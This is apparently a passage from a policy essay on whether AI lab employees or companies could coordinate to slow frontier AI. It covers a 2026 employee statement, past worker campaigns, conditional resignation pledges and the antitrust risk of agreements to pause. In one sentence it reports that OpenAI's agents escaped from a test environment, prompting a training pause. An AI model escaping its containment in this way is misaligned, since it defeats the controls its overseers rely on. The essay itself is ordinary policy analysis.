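The statement's signatories wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that every company did. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

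Signing the statement took little courage at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, so its employees may have taken slightly more of a risk. Nobody promised to resign, strike or give up anything if the government did nothing.

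The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many people would make sacrifices to slow AI down. It also doesn't show what share of staff are worried. Most people at these companies did not sign, but some may never have seen the statement and others may have thought it too weak.

The personal comments are more revealing, though only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories left one. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI can rapidly create better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". That is a much stronger position than his employer had endorsed. Schulman signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. After July, an OpenAI researcher who wanted a slowdown could point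 to the names of senior people at five competitors and assume that colleagues had seen them too.

Very little followed soon after the statement. A week later, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, supported it and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). OpenAI had paused some training, but Altman attributed that to the attack on Hugging Face, which the company had disclosed a week before the statement. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training again after its agents had escaped from another test environment.

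The accord that the White House was promoting by November is closer to what the signatories asked for. But Coxon's resignation and Amodei's September proposals came between the statement and the accord, so the statement may have helped only by making those proposals easier to take seriously. The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September used the statement as evidence of an illegal agreement.

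### When do employees win?

The cases suggest that employees win when the company believes many of them will leave and their demand either suits investors or is easy for the company to meet. OpenAI's staff won within days in 2023, when both conditions held. The people who signed the 2026 letter about the Pentagon met neither condition and got at most a change of wording.

Maven doesn't fit this pattern, because about a dozen resignations were no threat to a company of more than 80,000 people. The Google walkout of November 2018 doesn't fit it either. Some 20,000 employees protested over the company's handling of sexual harassment and returned to work the same day. A week later, Google stopped forcing harassment claims into private arbitration. Employees seem able to win a demand without seriously threatening the company if the demand is easy to grant and refusing it would look bad.

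Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, is a more awkward exception. About 1,400 employees signed a letter raising ethical objections in August 2018, and Google had abandoned the project by the following summer. The Chinese market could have been worth far more than Maven, and the letter contained no threat of mass resignation. But American politicians from both parties also attacked the plan, so continuing would have hurt Google politically.

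A campaign to slow a lab would need to combine a believable threat to leave with a demand that would be expensive for the company, and no AI company's staff have yet done this. In the earlier example, a place at the frontier was worth $100 billion a year, so a month's pause would cost about $8 billion, more than 900 times the initial value of the Maven contract.

Other professions have tried this combination, with opposite results. In 2007, nearly 13,000 Finnish nurses signed up to resign together unless their pay rose. Parliament passed an emergency law to force some of them to work, but employers agreed at the last moment to raise pay by more than 20 per cent over about four years. In 1981, around 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for better pay and shorter hours. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues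 who had stayed at work kept most flights running.

Several hundred frontier researchers might be as hard for a lab to replace as the nurses were. But the controllers' defeat shows that an employer may accept great expense rather than give way, particularly if it thinks conceding once would invite further demands. A lab that believes the race argument would have another reason to hold out.

### Promising to leave together

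Suppose 200 researchers at a lab would each resign if 100 did, but none wants to resign alone. In Granovetter's threshold model, nobody resigns, because nobody will go first. A conditional pledge could solve this, with each researcher promising to resign only if at least 100 people make the same promise. Someone trustworthy, such as a lawyer, keeps the names secret and announces nothing until 100 have signed. If only 99 sign, they all keep their jobs, and their managers need not find out about the pledge.

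A pledge to resign only if enough colleagues also sign removes the fear of leaving alone, but not the temptation to leave the resigning to others. A researcher may want 100 colleagues to leave and hope not to be one of them. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy for the similar problem of paying for public goods. Under his "dominant assurance contract", the organiser pays everyone who signed if too few people join. A researcher who expects the pledge to fail then gains by signing, and one who thinks their signature might be decisive also has a reason to sign. The organiser needs enough money to make the payments if the pledge fails.

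People may also break their promises. The Free State Project asked libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature, which arrived in 2016. By 2022, about 6,000 participants had moved. Some pledges were more than ten years old when the project reached its target, and moving house is different from changing jobs. But if researchers were no more reliable, a pledge with 100 names would produce about 30 resignations, and those 30 people would have resigned without most of the colleagues who had promised to join them.

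| Share who keep the promise | Average resignations from 100 signatures | Signatures needed for an average of 100 resignations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 112 |
| 60% | 60 | 167 |
| 30% | 30 | 334 |

If the average expected number of resignations is 100, there is roughly an even chance that fewer than 100 people will resign. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of resigning, independently of the others, the organisers would need about 185 signatures for a 95 per cent chance of at least 100 resignations. That is nearly everyone who is willing. In practice, people would watch one another, and if a few backed out early, many more could follow. The lawyer could reduce this risk by collecting signed resignation letters in advance and delivering them all together.

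Secrecy makes verification harder. The organisers must check that signatories work at the lab and aren't signing twice, but a worried manager would want to see their list of people planning to resign. A work email address proves employment, though the employer may be able to read the messages. Managers could also sign without intending to resign. If 30 of the 100 names belonged to people who did not intend to leave, the pledge would take effect with only 70 real supporters.

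Once the lab knew of the plan, it could try to pay people to stay. Paying 100 signatories $2 million each would cost $200 million, about a tenth of what a week's delay cost in the earlier example. The lab might need to persuade only the ten whom everyone else admired.

The lab could also hire replacements. If 100 of the 1,000 ordinary researchers in the earlier example left, and the lab replaced each within three months by someone 90 per cent as productive, it would fall about 15 days behind over two years. That is only 100 times the delay caused by one departure. Leaving together would slow the work by more than that if it exhausted the supply of good candidates. If each post took a year to fill and the replacements were 80 per cent as productive, the delay would grow to about six weeks.

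The organisers would also need to consider who signs and where the signatories would go. A walkout could do more harm than good if most of those leaving were safety researchers, or if they all joined the same competitor.

A pledge could cover several labs, for example by taking effect only if 100 people signed at each of three labs. Rivals would then gain less from any one lab's losses, but the condition would be much harder to meet. If each lab had a 50% chance of reaching 100 signatures, independently of the others, the chance of all three doing so would be only one in eight. Labs outside the pledge, in China or elsewhere, could still catch up.

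No group of lab employees appears to have published a pledge like this. The 2023 letter from OpenAI employees came closest, because people could see how many colleagues had signed before anyone had to leave. But it didn't commit signatories to resigning or set the number of signatures that would trigger resignations.

Most proposals for conditional promises have asked companies to make them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to human-level AI first. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office to ask Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too.

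Anthropic made a similar offer in June 2026. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". By November, Amodei was calling a halt infeasible. People can make a conditional promise without expecting to have to keep it if they believe the condition will never be met. The same would apply to a researcher who promised to leave if 100 colleagues did but privately expected only five to.

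### When companies agree to slow down

An agreement between labs would accomplish more than most walkouts, since it could slow several companies without anyone losing a job, but it is also much riskier legally. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example, and that a promise by rival labs to stop developing products looks very much like one.

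He applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. They would all resume once they had made the capability safe. The risk depends on how binding the labs' commitments are.

| Arrangement | What makes a lab stop | Antitrust risk |
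|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have agreed nothing |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all the labs use | Moderate, since one lab's failed test still restricts the others |
| Formal agreement | A promise to its competitors | High |
| Legal requirement | A law that sets the danger level | Largely removed |

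Features such as inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause trustworthy, but they would also be good evidence of an agreement in an antitrust case. Pleading safety may not help, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

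Four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, on 18 September, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down and so giving paying customers less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say it began with the July statement, whose signatories had acknowledged that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026).

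The case looks weak on its central point. Publicly supporting a proposal on the same day isn't the same as making a deal, and Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger models in November while still arguing about what to measure. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The July statement only made a request to the government. But even a weak case can make a company's lawyers nervous about letting its researchers talk to competitors.

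Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, partly agrees with Altman. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The idea has since met a lot of suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for exemptions were sincere in also asking for regulation (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*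 (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a business group's question in November also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)). Guidance would be easier to correct than a statute, but it wouldn't prevent private customers from suing.

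Employees who agree to leave together are in a different legal position. Since 1914, American antitrust law has recognised that human labour "is not a commodity", and it generally lets workers organise without treating them as a conspiracy. That protection weakens if workers coordinate with businesses. If one lab's executives helped organise a walkout at a competitor, it could look like an attack on that competitor, so the kind of employer support that made the July statement safe to sign could create legal risk for a walkout.

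Organisers have to consider labour law as well as antitrust law. American labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but it excludes managers and may not cover a protest about a product's danger to the public. A lab might therefore be free to dismiss employees for planning a walkout over the risk of human extinction. Ordinary researchers could reduce the antitrust risk by keeping executives out of a pledge, but they would lose the signatories who drew press coverage to the July statement.
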